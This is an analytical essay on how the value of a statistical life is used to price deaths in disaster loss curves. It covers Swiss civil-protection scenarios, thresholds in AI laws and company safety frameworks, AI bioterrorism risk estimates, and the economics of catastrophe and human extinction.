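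The Federal Office for Civil Protection warns that the marginal costs may decisively affect the totals and that it must check them periodically, but it does not publish totals calculated with lower and higher marginal costs. The "Sensitivity analyses" section of its *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2020* (2020) compared the experts' estimates for floods, windstorms and road accidents involving hazardous material with models built on historical data, and found that they agreed well. This supports the estimates of harm and frequency for three familiar hazards, but it does not test whether the marginal costs are right, such as 7.4 million francs for a death or 87 billion for a ruined reputation.

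### Recomputing the Swiss earthquake

The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Erdbeben* (2026), the file on earthquakes, gives enough detail to recalculate most of the loss figure. In its scenario, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake strikes a densely built area on a weekday morning in late spring. It kills about 1,600 people and injures 15,200, of whom 2,200 have life-threatening injuries. About 200,000 people need emergency shelter for an average of three weeks, and a million people are short of drinking water for a week.

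| Harm | Calculation | Billion francs |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,600 × 7.4 million | 11.8 |
| Injuries | (2,200 + 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.003 × 10,000) × 500,000 | 1.3 |
| People needing help | 18 million person-days × 250 | 4.5 |
| Damaged ecosystems | 450 km² × half a year × 330,000 | 0.1 |
| Lost assets and cost of the response | as in the file | 87.0 |
| Lost economic output | as in the file | 42.0 |
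| Supply failures | 9.4 million weighted person-days × 500 | 4.7 |
| Total | | 151.4 |

Some of the durations are assumptions. In the file, 36,000 people need housing for "months to years" and 100,000 lose road or rail links for months to a year, and the table uses a full year for both groups. It uses one day for each evacuated person and each person who needs psychological help, which is the office's usual practice.

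*Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025*, the Federal Office for Civil Protection's main report on the results, estimates that the earthquake occurs about once in 1,200 years and causes an average loss of about 130 million francs a year. These figures imply a total loss of about 156 billion francs, about 5 billion more than the recomputed sum. The recomputed sum leaves out disorder, heritage, reputation and trust, for which the earthquake file gives severity classes but no quantities. These omissions could explain the gap, but so could rounding in the published figures.

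Deaths account for about 8% of the earthquake's total, so doubling the price of a life would raise the total by about 8%. Between the 2020 and 2025 editions, the office raised the price from 6.2 million to 7.4 million francs, which added about 1.9 billion francs, or little more than 1%, to the earthquake's total.

The price put on a life matters more in the pandemic scenario, Switzerland's largest risk. A quarter of the population catches the disease and 0.4% of those infected die. In a country of about nine million people, that is 9,000 deaths, valued at 67 billion francs. The published average damage is 8.8 billion francs a year for an event expected about once in 30 years, which implies total damage of roughly 264 billion, so deaths make up about a quarter of it. In the electricity shortage, the second-largest risk, almost 90% of the damage is lost economic output, so the price of a life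 hardly matters.

### Counting the same loss twice

The more kinds of harm an analyst adds up, the easier it is to count one twice, most commonly lost earnings. When people say what they would pay to avoid dying, they are already thinking of the life their future income would buy, so adding victims' lost wages to the VSL counts that income again. Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013) apply the same reasoning to injuries in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, written for the US Department of Transportation, where they say that willingness to pay should in principle cover both the pain and the reduced income.

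If $150 billion of the epidemic's $500 billion in economic damage was money that the 100,000 victims would have earned and spent on themselves, the total loss should be $1.77 trillion instead of $1.92 trillion. The total should still include losses that no victim's VSL covers, such as the output lost when factories close because survivors are ill or afraid, and the taxes that the dead would have paid for other people's benefit.

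Compensation can cause the same error. If a company pays $1 million to a bereaved family, the payment transfers money without making society as a whole poorer, so a societal-loss curve that already includes the VSL should leave it out. An analyst also has to check what an official value includes. The British workplace regulator's figure, for instance, already covers lost output and health care, so these should not be counted again under economic damage.

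The Federal Office for Civil Protection has several rules to prevent double counting. Someone who dies of their injuries counts as a death, not as an injury. Running emergency shelters counts as a response cost, while the 250 francs per person-day covers only the burden on the people who need shelter. Drinking water cut off by drought counts as a supply failure, not as ecosystem damage. In a heatwave, the experts subtract the people who would have died of dehydration in an ordinary summer.

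These rules do not remove every overlap. The office's 7.4 million francs per death consists of 5 million for the death itself and 2.4 million for lost labour and consumer spending. But the experts estimate lost economic output separately, as a fall in national income, and that fall already includes the missing work of the dead. In the earthquake, this double counting could inflate the total by at most 1,600 deaths × 2.4 million, or 3.8 billion francs, which is under 3%. In the pandemic, it could add about 22 billion, or 8%. Damage to reputation may also overlap with lost output, because the office's definition includes tourists avoiding the country, and the money they would have spent is part of lost output.

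### Treating the price of a life as a chance event

A computer simulation can draw the VSL at random each year, as it does the number of deaths. This gives a misleading curve, even though it looks more thorough than using a single VSL.

Suppose an analyst thinks a death is equally likely to be worth $7.1 million or $28.4 million, and so uses each value in half of the simulated epidemics. The epidemics then cost either $1.21 trillion or $3.34 trillion, although each kills 100,000 people. The curve shows a 0.05% yearly chance of losing at least $3.34 trillion, which is wrong at either price. The chance is 0.1% if a death is worth $28.4 million and zero if it is worth $7.1 million. The right price is uncertain, but unlike the number of deaths, it does not vary from year to year.

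Drawing prices at random can also hide the fact that a risk limit is exceeded at one of the prices. The chance of losing $2 billion in a year is 0.1% at the lower price and 1.1% at the higher one. A simulation that uses each price half the time gives 0.6%, and a developer with a limit of 1% would conclude that it was within the limit. Plotting a separate curve for each price would show that the developer exceeds the limit at the higher price.

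The US Department of Transportation had encouraged analysts to use random simulation to combine the uncertain quantities in a safety study. In 2013 Trottenberg and Rivkin made an exception for the value of a statistical life (VSL), because the department could not reliably estimate its distribution. They set low and high test values of $5.2 million and $12.9 million around a central value of $9.1 million. The range came from one of the nine wage studies behind the central value and included the estimates from the other eight.

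If the two test values were raised in proportion to the 2025 value, they would be about $8.1 million and $20.1 million. The developer would switch from eliminating the outage to eliminating the cyberattack at roughly $16.7 million, which is between the two.

An analyst who has a defensible distribution for the VSL can draw one value from it, apply that value to all the simulated years and plot the curve. Repeating this with many values gives a band of curves, whose width shows how much the choice of VSL matters. But some disagreements about the VSL are moral, such as whether a child's death should count for more than an old person's, and no data can supply probabilities for those.

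Trottenberg and Rivkin also describe a "break-even" VSL, the price per death at which a measure's benefits would equal its costs. Suppose a safeguard against the cyberattack costs $16 million a year and would prevent $10 million of damage and 0.6 deaths in an average year. It breaks even at $10 million per death, so the developer only has to decide whether preventing a death is worth at least that much.

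## What prices do AI laws and risk studies already imply?

Several AI laws and company safety policies treat a number of deaths and a sum of money as equally serious. Dividing the money by the deaths gives a price per death, the implied exchange rate. Lawmakers and companies probably never meant to price a life, so anyone who wants to use the figure on a loss exceedance curve should first look at how it arises.

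### Thresholds in laws and company policies

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency act, defines catastrophic risk using thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, which implies a price of $20 million per person. An earlier draft, analysed by the California State Assembly, used 100 people and the same $1 billion, or $10 million per person. The two $1 billion thresholds cover slightly different losses, since the draft counted damage to "rights in money or property" and the final law counts damage to property or its loss.

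New York made the same change. Its RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models, also had a threshold of 100 people when the governor signed it in December 2025. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals that version and adopts California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York text also excludes any fall in share value, so a $50 billion fall in a company's market value would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

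OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It uses California's numbers for both, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. The framework does not mention injuries, so here the $20 million ($1 billion divided by 50) is a price per death. No such price can be calculated from the EU's rules, because EU law defines systemic risk in terms such as serious effects on public health or safety, without a number of deaths or euros.

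OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Dividing $100 billion by 1,000 people gives $100 million per person, but the wording is loose enough to also fit $200 billion and 9,000 people, which gives $22 million per person, or $900 billion and 2,000 people, which gives $450 million.

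| Rule | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | more than 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion of money or property | $10 million |
| SB 53, final | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion of property | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, amended | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion of property | $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | more than 50 dead | $1 billion of property | $20 million |
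| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions in economic damage | about $100 million |

### Why an "or" is weak evidence of a price

The implied price of a casualty rose from $10 million in California's draft to $20 million in the final law because the legislature halved the number of casualties in the threshold and left the $1 billion unchanged. Legislators probably wanted the law to cover smaller disasters and kept $1 billion because it is a round number, rather than deciding that a casualty was twice as bad as they had thought. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how they valued a casualty, even though both prices look sensible beside the US transport department's value of $14.2 million per death, which lies between them.

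The change would matter to anyone who used the ratio as a price per death. The invented AI developer's choice switches at about $16.7 million per death, so it would eliminate the outage at the draft's price and the cyberattack at the final law's price.

A price also allows an analyst to add deaths and damage together, which an "or" does not. Write n for the number of casualties and D for the damage in dollars. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if

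n > 50 or D > $1 billion,

whereas a rule based on a price of $20 million would count it if

D + $20 million × n > $1 billion.

At $20 million per death, an incident that kills 40 people and does $900 million of damage is a $1.7 billion loss, yet it falls below both of SB 53's thresholds. An incident that kills 51 people and does no damage is a $1.02 billion loss and exceeds one of them. On a graph with casualties on one axis and dollars of damage on the other, the incidents that total $1 billion at this price lie on a sloping line from 50 casualties to $1 billion. Because SB 53 joins its thresholds with "or", the incidents below both fill a rectangle. The line meets the thresholds only at its two endpoints, and the implied exchange rate comes from those points alone.

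Even there, the two harms need not be equally bad. A legislature could think that 51 casualties are far more than enough to justify regulation and that $1 billion is barely enough. It would then value a casualty at more than $20 million, but no one could tell that from the law.

The Californian and New York laws also count a serious injury the same as a death, so the $20 million is a price per death only if all 50 people die. The transport department values a "serious" injury at 0.105 of a death, though its definition may differ from the legal one. On that scale, 50 serious injuries amount to 5.25 deaths, and setting them equal to $1 billion implies $190 million per death. Ten deaths and 40 serious injuries would imply about $70 million per death.

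The cause of the harm matters too. In New York, an incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. An ordinary outage that cost customers $2 billion would not count.

These thresholds mark a point on the horizontal axis of an exceedance curve but don't give a height, because both laws refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk without setting a maximum acceptable probability. The invented developer faces a 1.1% yearly chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people, though the cyberattack falls under the laws only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. With a threshold of 100 deaths, the chance would be 0.1%, because the cyberattack kills 60.

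### Righetti's $100 billion a year

Prices are often more explicit in risk studies. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how much AI could increase the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Righetti put the yearly chance at 0.15% without further AI progress, and at 1.05% if AI systems crossed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per death, the extra 12,000 deaths come to $105 billion a year, which Righetti gives as about $100 billion.

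Righetti calls the price a "normative assumption" and lists several alternatives. One values each lost year of life at $100,000 and assumes 30 lost years per death, which gives $3 million. Another scales the value of life by income and gives $1.3 million. These prices would put the extra deaths at $36 billion or $16 billion a year instead of $105 billion. The appendix seems to contain remnants of a lower price. One heading gives $3 million per death, and the text below it values 2.5 million deaths at $9 trillion, but at $8.75 million each they come to about $22 trillion. Righetti reports deaths separately from dollars because the price is debatable, which also makes a slip like this easy to spot.

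The number of deaths is more uncertain than the price per death. Righetti's highest price is about seven times the lowest, whereas the 90% range for deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a ratio of about 250. The median estimates of eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. That increase of 6,000 is half of Righetti's and would be worth about $53 billion at the same price.

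The estimates of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year also don't match Righetti's typical epidemic, which kills 2.5 million people. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 expected deaths a year, and a 1.05% chance is 26,250. Probably, 2,000 and 14,000 are medians from many simulations, while 2.5 million is a mean that a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. A yearly average loss should use means throughout. Multiplying the two probabilities by 2.5 million puts the increase at 22,500 deaths, or $197 billion, a year. This correction raises the total by about as much as doubling the price of a life would. The true mean is probably higher still, because the probabilities also look like medians of wide ranges.

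An exceedance curve avoids some of this problem because it shows the whole range of outcomes. In Righetti's estimate, an epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths, so the yearly chance of one is a point on an F-N curve. The 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a few very large values, half of epidemics kill at least 1 million people and 5% kill at least 10 million, which gives two more points.

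| Deaths | Value at $8.75 million each | Yearly chance, baseline | Yearly chance, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | $87.5 billion | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 1 million or more | $8.75 trillion | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| 10 million or more | $87.5 trillion | 0.008% | 0.05% |

Even in the AI scenario, no such epidemic occurs in about 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year, the loss is most likely in the trillions of dollars, so no single year's loss is close to the $100 billion average.

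The $100 billion covers deaths alone. Righetti estimates that a pandemic also causes $570,000 of economic damage for each person it kills, which would raise the price per death from $8.75 million to $9.32 million. Other harm is much larger relative to deaths in the Swiss government's pandemic scenario, where deaths account for about a quarter of the total and everything else, including illness, comes to roughly 22 million francs per death. That scenario involves a milder disease in a rich country, where comparatively few people die and lost output is expensive.

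Counting losses in raw dollars also gives little weight to losses among the poor. In one of Righetti's illustrations, people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries lose 10% of their income and everyone else loses nothing. World output falls by only 0.8%, but the average person loses 5.2% of their income. Righetti discusses giving extra weight to such losses but leaves this adjustment out of the headline figure.

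### Dollars for cyberattacks, casualties for epidemics

The safety policies of AI companies are hard to compare, partly because many of them have no unit of harm at all. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate such language into common minimum thresholds. For each type of attack they calculate

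expected harm per year = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm when it does. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

Their approach builds on *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by Murray and colleagues, which sets out six steps from defining a scenario to estimating its expected harm. The formula works in any unit, so the analyst has to choose one for h. Anterola and colleagues use dollars for cyberattacks and casualties for biological attacks, because converting casualties to dollars would require a rate that people could dispute.

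This avoids the dispute but leaves out part of the harm in both cases. The invented developer's cyberattack would count as $1 billion, without its 60 deaths, and the epidemic would count as 100,000 deaths, without its $500 billion of economic damage. It assumes that cyberattacks cause only financial losses and epidemics cause only deaths, which may be a fair approximation for most ransomware but is a poor one for an attack on a hospital. The developer also couldn't tell whether a given sum would do more good spent on cyber safeguards or biological ones.

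There is also no biological threshold in casualties to examine yet. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a number, so for biology their method only identifies what researchers would still need to measure.

The paper *Dark Speculation* applies insurers' mathematics to AI catastrophes and gives each event a single non-negative loss, which hides the price placed on each death. Suppose one underwriter expects an epidemic to kill 100,000 people and prices each death at $5 million, while another expects 50,000 deaths and prices each at $10 million. If both add $500 billion of economic damage, both report a loss of $1 trillion, although the first expects twice as many deaths. If they recorded the deaths, the damage and the price per death separately, they could still use the same model, and others could see where their estimates differed.

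### Annual totals and single incidents

Thresholds and estimates often measure different things even when both are in dollars. SB 53's threshold is $1 billion of property damage in one incident. Anterola and colleagues start from the annual damage from all cybercrime worldwide, which they put at about $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes spending on defence, which is not property damage, and leaves out stolen intellectual property. They acknowledge that it does not match the law and use it only as a rough guide to scale.

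The mismatch can make a threshold look exceeded when it is not. If AI increased cybercrime by 1%, it would add $5 billion a year in damage, five times SB 53's $1 billion figure. But most cybercrimes are small. In 2024 the FBI's internet crime centre received 859,532 complaints with total losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint. At that average, $5 billion in damage would come from about 260,000 separate crimes, each far below $1 billion.

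Insurers separate these questions with two kinds of exceedance curve. A threshold for one incident belongs on the occurrence curve, and an annual total belongs on the aggregate curve. An average doesn't belong on either, and comparing it with a single-incident threshold can make a risk look too small or too large. The invented developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of an incident that does more than $1 billion of damage and a 1.1% chance of one that kills more than 50 people, which are the thresholds in SB 53. Its economic damage averages $530 million a year and its deaths average 100.6 a year, so an analyst who compared these averages with the thresholds would conclude that the developer was safe on money and in breach on deaths.

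Righetti makes a similar comparison with the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and concludes that the AI scenario meets it. But the $100 billion in that comparison is an average over many years, most of them without an epidemic. It is also the value of lost lives, whereas OpenAI's dollar threshold refers to economic damage, and deaths have a separate threshold. The deaths threshold is easier to apply because it doesn't require putting a price on lives. Every epidemic in Righetti's study would meet it, since each kills more than 10,000 people, but so would the epidemics that could happen without AI's help. AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, and a definition based only on the size of the harm doesn't account for that increase.

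## Does a price per life hold when thousands, or everyone, could die?

The official prices of a life come from small risks that people mostly face individually. An exceedance curve applies the same prices to events that could kill 100,000 people, or everyone. The prices might not hold for such events because each person's own chance of dying is large, or because so many people die together, and either can happen without the other. If an epidemic kills 100,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people, the average person's chance of dying in it is only about 1 in 82,000. Someone who plays Russian roulette has a 1 in 6 chance of dying, but nobody else is in danger.

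### One person and a growing risk

In a 1980 paper, Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, worked out how the price of one person's life changes as the risk grows. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard measured willingness to accept by the money a person would demand to take a black pill with a known chance of killing them instantly and painlessly. Willingness to pay is what the person would pay for a white pill that removes a danger they already face.

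Howard's example is a 25-year-old man who can expect to live another 46 years and has $20,000 a year to spend beyond bare survival. For small risks, the two amounts are almost equal, at $2.43 million multiplied by the chance of death, but for large risks they differ greatly.

| Chance of death | Least he would accept to take the risk | Most he would pay to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $243 | about $243 |
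| 1 in 1,000 | about $2,430 | about $2,430 |
| 1 in 6 | no sum is enough | less than $363,000 |
| Certain | no sum is enough | $363,000 |

The man can pay only what he has. Selling his income of $20,000 a year for life would raise at most $363,000, the price of buying such an income. No payment would persuade him to accept more than a 10.3% chance of death, because Howard assumed that money can improve a life only up to a point. On a scale where immediate death scores 0 and a life with unlimited money scores 1, the man's present life scores 0.897. A chance of death above 10.3% would bring his expected score below that, even with unlimited money. If money could instead improve life without limit, some sum would be enough for any risk short of certain death.

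More recent data also show the gap between the two kinds of price. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, cite an estimate by Hugonnier and colleagues, based on American health spending, that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is about $8.4 million but a person would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death.

Howard wanted people to use the price only where it holds, so he stated it per "micromort", a one-in-a-million chance of death. The man in the example values a micromort at $2.43. The risk of dying in a road accident in the United States in 1966 was 270 micromorts a year, so he would pay $656 a year to eliminate it. Howard thought the price held up to about 1,000 micromorts, or a 0.1% chance of death.

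Most mass-death events stay within that limit when each person's risk is measured before the event. The 1918 influenza killed 4 to 5% of the population of Europe and the United States. A pandemic that kills 4% of the population and has a 2% chance of happening each year adds 800 micromorts a year to each person's risk. Martin and Pindyck rely on this when they use the VSL for pandemics. The same reasoning would not justify using the VSL for people who live beside a dangerous laboratory and bear most of the risk themselves.

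### Should deaths count for more when they happen together?

Adding up damage at a fixed price per death treats 100,000 deaths in one epidemic the same as 100,000 separate fatal accidents. An analyst who thinks the epidemic is worse can replace the number of deaths, N, with N to the power a, where a is greater than 1. At a = 1.2, 100,000 deaths count as a million. At $14.2 million per death, the invented AI developer's epidemic then costs $14.7 trillion instead of $1.92 trillion.

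The weight also affects much smaller events. The 60 deaths in the cyberattack count as 136, which raises the attack's loss from $1.85 billion to $2.93 billion. The developer would now eliminate the cyberattack instead of the outage, and any exponent above about 1.04 would change its choice. The result also depends on what counts as one event. At a = 1.2, ten outbreaks that each kill 10,000 people count as 631,000 deaths, while a single outbreak that kills 100,000 counts as a million.

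Some European regulators build a similar weight into the limit line on an F-N curve. The line is straight when both axes are logarithmic, and a risk is intolerable if its curve crosses the line. The table shows how often two such lines would allow accidents of each size, if both allow an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years.

| Deaths | Line with slope −1 | Line with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
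| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |

A slope of −1 allows an accident that is ten times as deadly to happen a tenth as often. If a risk follows this line, accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people cause as many deaths per year on average as those that kill 10 to 100, so the line gives no extra weight to large accidents. A slope of −2 allows the deadlier accident only a hundredth as often, as if the harm grew with the square of the deaths. The developer's epidemic, with a frequency of once in 1,000 years, would exceed both limits, since even the line with a slope of −1 allows 100,000 deaths only once in 10 million years.

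Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, object that limit lines have little theoretical basis. They also note that applying one means judging a risk by the point where its curve is worst relative to the line. A safety measure that saved many lives elsewhere on the curve would not improve that judgment.

### What the public wants

Regulators have often defended giving large accidents extra weight by saying that the public fears them more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed more willing to accept many small accidents than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total. But Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, found that agencies had adopted the extra weight without evidence that ordinary people wanted it.

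Experiments since the 1980s have typically asked people to choose between policies with the same expected number of deaths, one of which has a wider spread of possible tolls. Choosing the narrower spread is called catastrophe aversion, but in most of the experiments people tended to choose the wider one. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results. People tended to choose the wider spread in 13 of them and showed catastrophe aversion in three, and the other three were mixed.

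One of the three exceptions is *Equity and Public Risk*, a 1982 note by Hammerton and colleagues. They asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain, or for all 100 to face an independent 1% chance of death. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, the option that rules out several deaths in a year. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose the independent 1% chances.

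In a study of the London Underground, only 20% of 222 people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. The type of hazard seems to matter. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents, whereas Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents, with the number of deaths raised to an exponent of about 0.84. At that exponent, 100,000 deaths in one accident would count as only about 16,000.

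I would not use these results to justify an exponent below 1. They come from hypothetical questions, mostly about fewer than 1,000 deaths, and wording can reverse the answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 72% of people preferred a sure outcome to a gamble when the options were worded as lives saved, but 78% preferred the gamble when the same options were worded as deaths.

Some of the choices are probably about fairness. Keller and Sarin asked how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of death, while giving all the serum to one half would leave those people with a 5% chance and the others with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. This counts as accepting catastrophe because equal doses spread the possible death tolls more widely, but the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 to 3.00 deaths, so surely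 nobody chose on that basis.

*Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* casts some doubt on another common explanation, that people grow numb as the death toll rises and care less about each further death. Its participants tended to choose risky rescues, but their willingness to save one more person did not fall significantly as the number in danger grew.

### Arguments about extra weight

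The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends giving extra weight to very large death tolls with an example in which three problems each cause 200 expected deaths. The first kills 200 people for certain, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million Americans. Sunstein would give the third priority, because losing two-thirds of a country is more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. That seems right, since the survivors would also lose most of their hospitals, farms and government.

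But the economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in which it is better for people to risk dying together. A family of four must fly, and one of four aircraft has a hidden defect. Each member has the same chance of dying however they divide themselves, but if they all take the same aircraft, there is almost no chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others.

Giving large tolls extra weight can also lead to more deaths. At a = 1.2, each death in an epidemic that kills 100,000 people counts as ten, so a regulator would prefer preventing one expected death in such an epidemic to preventing nine in separate accidents. The extra weight can conflict with fairness too. The decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed that, when people's risks are independent, making those risks more equal widens the spread of possible tolls. A regulator who weights large tolls more heavily may therefore favour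 leaving a few people in greater danger.

A loss exceedance curve is better if it counts every death equally and adds the collapse of hospitals or food supplies as separate damage. The curve already shows how likely the largest losses are, so a decision maker who especially fears them can set a stricter limit for them. Giving deaths in larger disasters extra weight as well would count that fear twice.

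### A loss that nobody could pay

At $14.2 million each, the lives of 8.2 billion people come to about $116 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of world output. At the OECD's world value of $2.7 million, the total is $22 quadrillion, or about 200 years of output. The total can exceed decades of output even well short of extinction. Martin and Pindyck calculate that, at the usual VSL, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3 quadrillion, almost four times the present value of everything the United States will produce over 40 years.

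The $116 quadrillion figure makes sense only when multiplied by a small probability. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $116 billion, or $14.20 per person, which people in rich countries could easily pay. Removing a 1% chance would be worth $142,000 per person, which most people in the world could not afford. The figure is least meaningful on the horizontal axis of an exceedance curve, which shows the whole loss before it is multiplied by a probability.

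According to Rheinberger and Treich, the judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at $336 quadrillion in the 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Posner multiplied a population of 12 billion in 2100 by a VSL of $28 million, raised to reflect the horror of extinction. A hostile review from the Mises Institute reports that Posner's estimate was $600 trillion, which is 560 times smaller. In a talk covered by Reason magazine, Posner valued the deaths of 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, made up of $7 million per life and another $300 trillion for pain and suffering. That is more than the $600 trillion for extinction, so together the two figures would make losing 100 million Americans worse than losing everyone. No one could pay any of these sums, and Posner may have used them for different purposes.

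### What a society would give up

In work on climate change published in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman avoided adding up individual lives by treating society as one person deciding how much to spend on lowering the chance of their own death. The resulting price is like a VSL for civilisation as a whole. It can't be observed in any market, yet the result of the analysis can depend almost entirely on it. If the probability of a loss falls to a tenth each time the loss grows tenfold, each tenfold band adds the same amount to the average loss. The average therefore keeps rising as larger losses are included, until the analyst sets a maximum loss. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns tails of this sort, and he concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot handle them.

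Martin and Pindyck instead express deaths as a cut in everyone's consumption. They assume that the VSL is about seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime. If people are moderately averse to risk (a coefficient of 2 in the standard model), an event that kills a share φ of the population is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 7φ).

The next table compares this with simply adding up the VSLs.

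| Share of people killed | Sum of VSLs, as a share of everyone's lifetime consumption | Equivalent cut in everyone's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 50% | 350% | 78% |
| 100% | 700% | 87.5% |

The two methods nearly agree when 1% of people die. When half die, the sum is three and a half times everything that everyone will ever consume, while the equivalent cut stays below 100%. But the bottom row is hard to believe, because it makes extinction exactly as bad as everyone living on an eighth of what they have now, and most people would surely rather live on that much than die.

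Martin and Pindyck then estimate how much of its consumption a society would permanently give up to avoid future pandemics. With one pandemic every 50 years and an average toll of 4%, the share is about 10%. It would be about a third lower without the risk of severe recessions, because people who may become poorer have more reason to avoid any further loss.

The values of avoiding different catastrophes therefore cannot simply be added together. In the same calculation, society would give up 23% of its consumption to avoid severe recessions and 10% to avoid pandemics, but less than 31% to avoid both. Martin and Pindyck (2017, *Death and Destruction*), in slides on their earlier work, give the example of five catastrophes that would each be worth averting alone. It may be right to avert only three, because paying to avert some leaves less money for the others.

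### Spending against extinction by AI

Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does not price extinction. The question is what share of national income, s, people should spend to make it less likely, if they care only about their own lives. The best share satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = e × δ × v.

Here δ is the chance of extinction, e is the percentage by which that chance falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, v is about 180. If δ is 1% and e is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income.

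The full model lets e and δ change with spending. In the main case, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's income would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending cannot exceed income in this model, as it can in the simple sum, because each further dollar spent leaves people with less to live on and makes the next dollar harder to give up.

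Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. If the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar of spending would bring only about 30 cents of benefit, so the best amount would be zero. If extinction is priced at $116 quadrillion, removing the same 0.1% risk would be worth $116 trillion, about a year of world output. The price of extinction alone is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend, which also depends on how likely extinction is and how well the spending works.

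### People not yet born

All these calculations leave out the people who would have lived later. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, sets out the two main views on whether to count them. On the total view, a future with more worthwhile lives is better, so extinction also destroys the value of every life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off.

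On the total view, the price also depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a later life counts. Suppose the population would stay at 8.2 billion and people would live for 75 years, so about 110 million would be born each year. At $14.2 million per life, each year's births are worth about $1.55 quadrillion. Dividing that by the discount rate gives the present value of all future births.

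| Who counts | Discount rate | Price of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | – | $116 quadrillion |
| People alive now and later | 3% | $168 quadrillion |
| People alive now and later | 1% | $272 quadrillion |
| People alive now and later | 0.1% | $1.7 quintillion |
| People alive now and later | 0 | no limit |

Economists often discount future income at 3 to 5% a year, but Leigh argues against doing the same with lives because, at 5%, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. Without discounting, though, the total value of future lives has no limit unless humanity would eventually end anyway. The $14.2 million figure also doesn't directly apply to future people, since it measures what living people pay to stay alive, and people who don't yet exist can't pay to be born.

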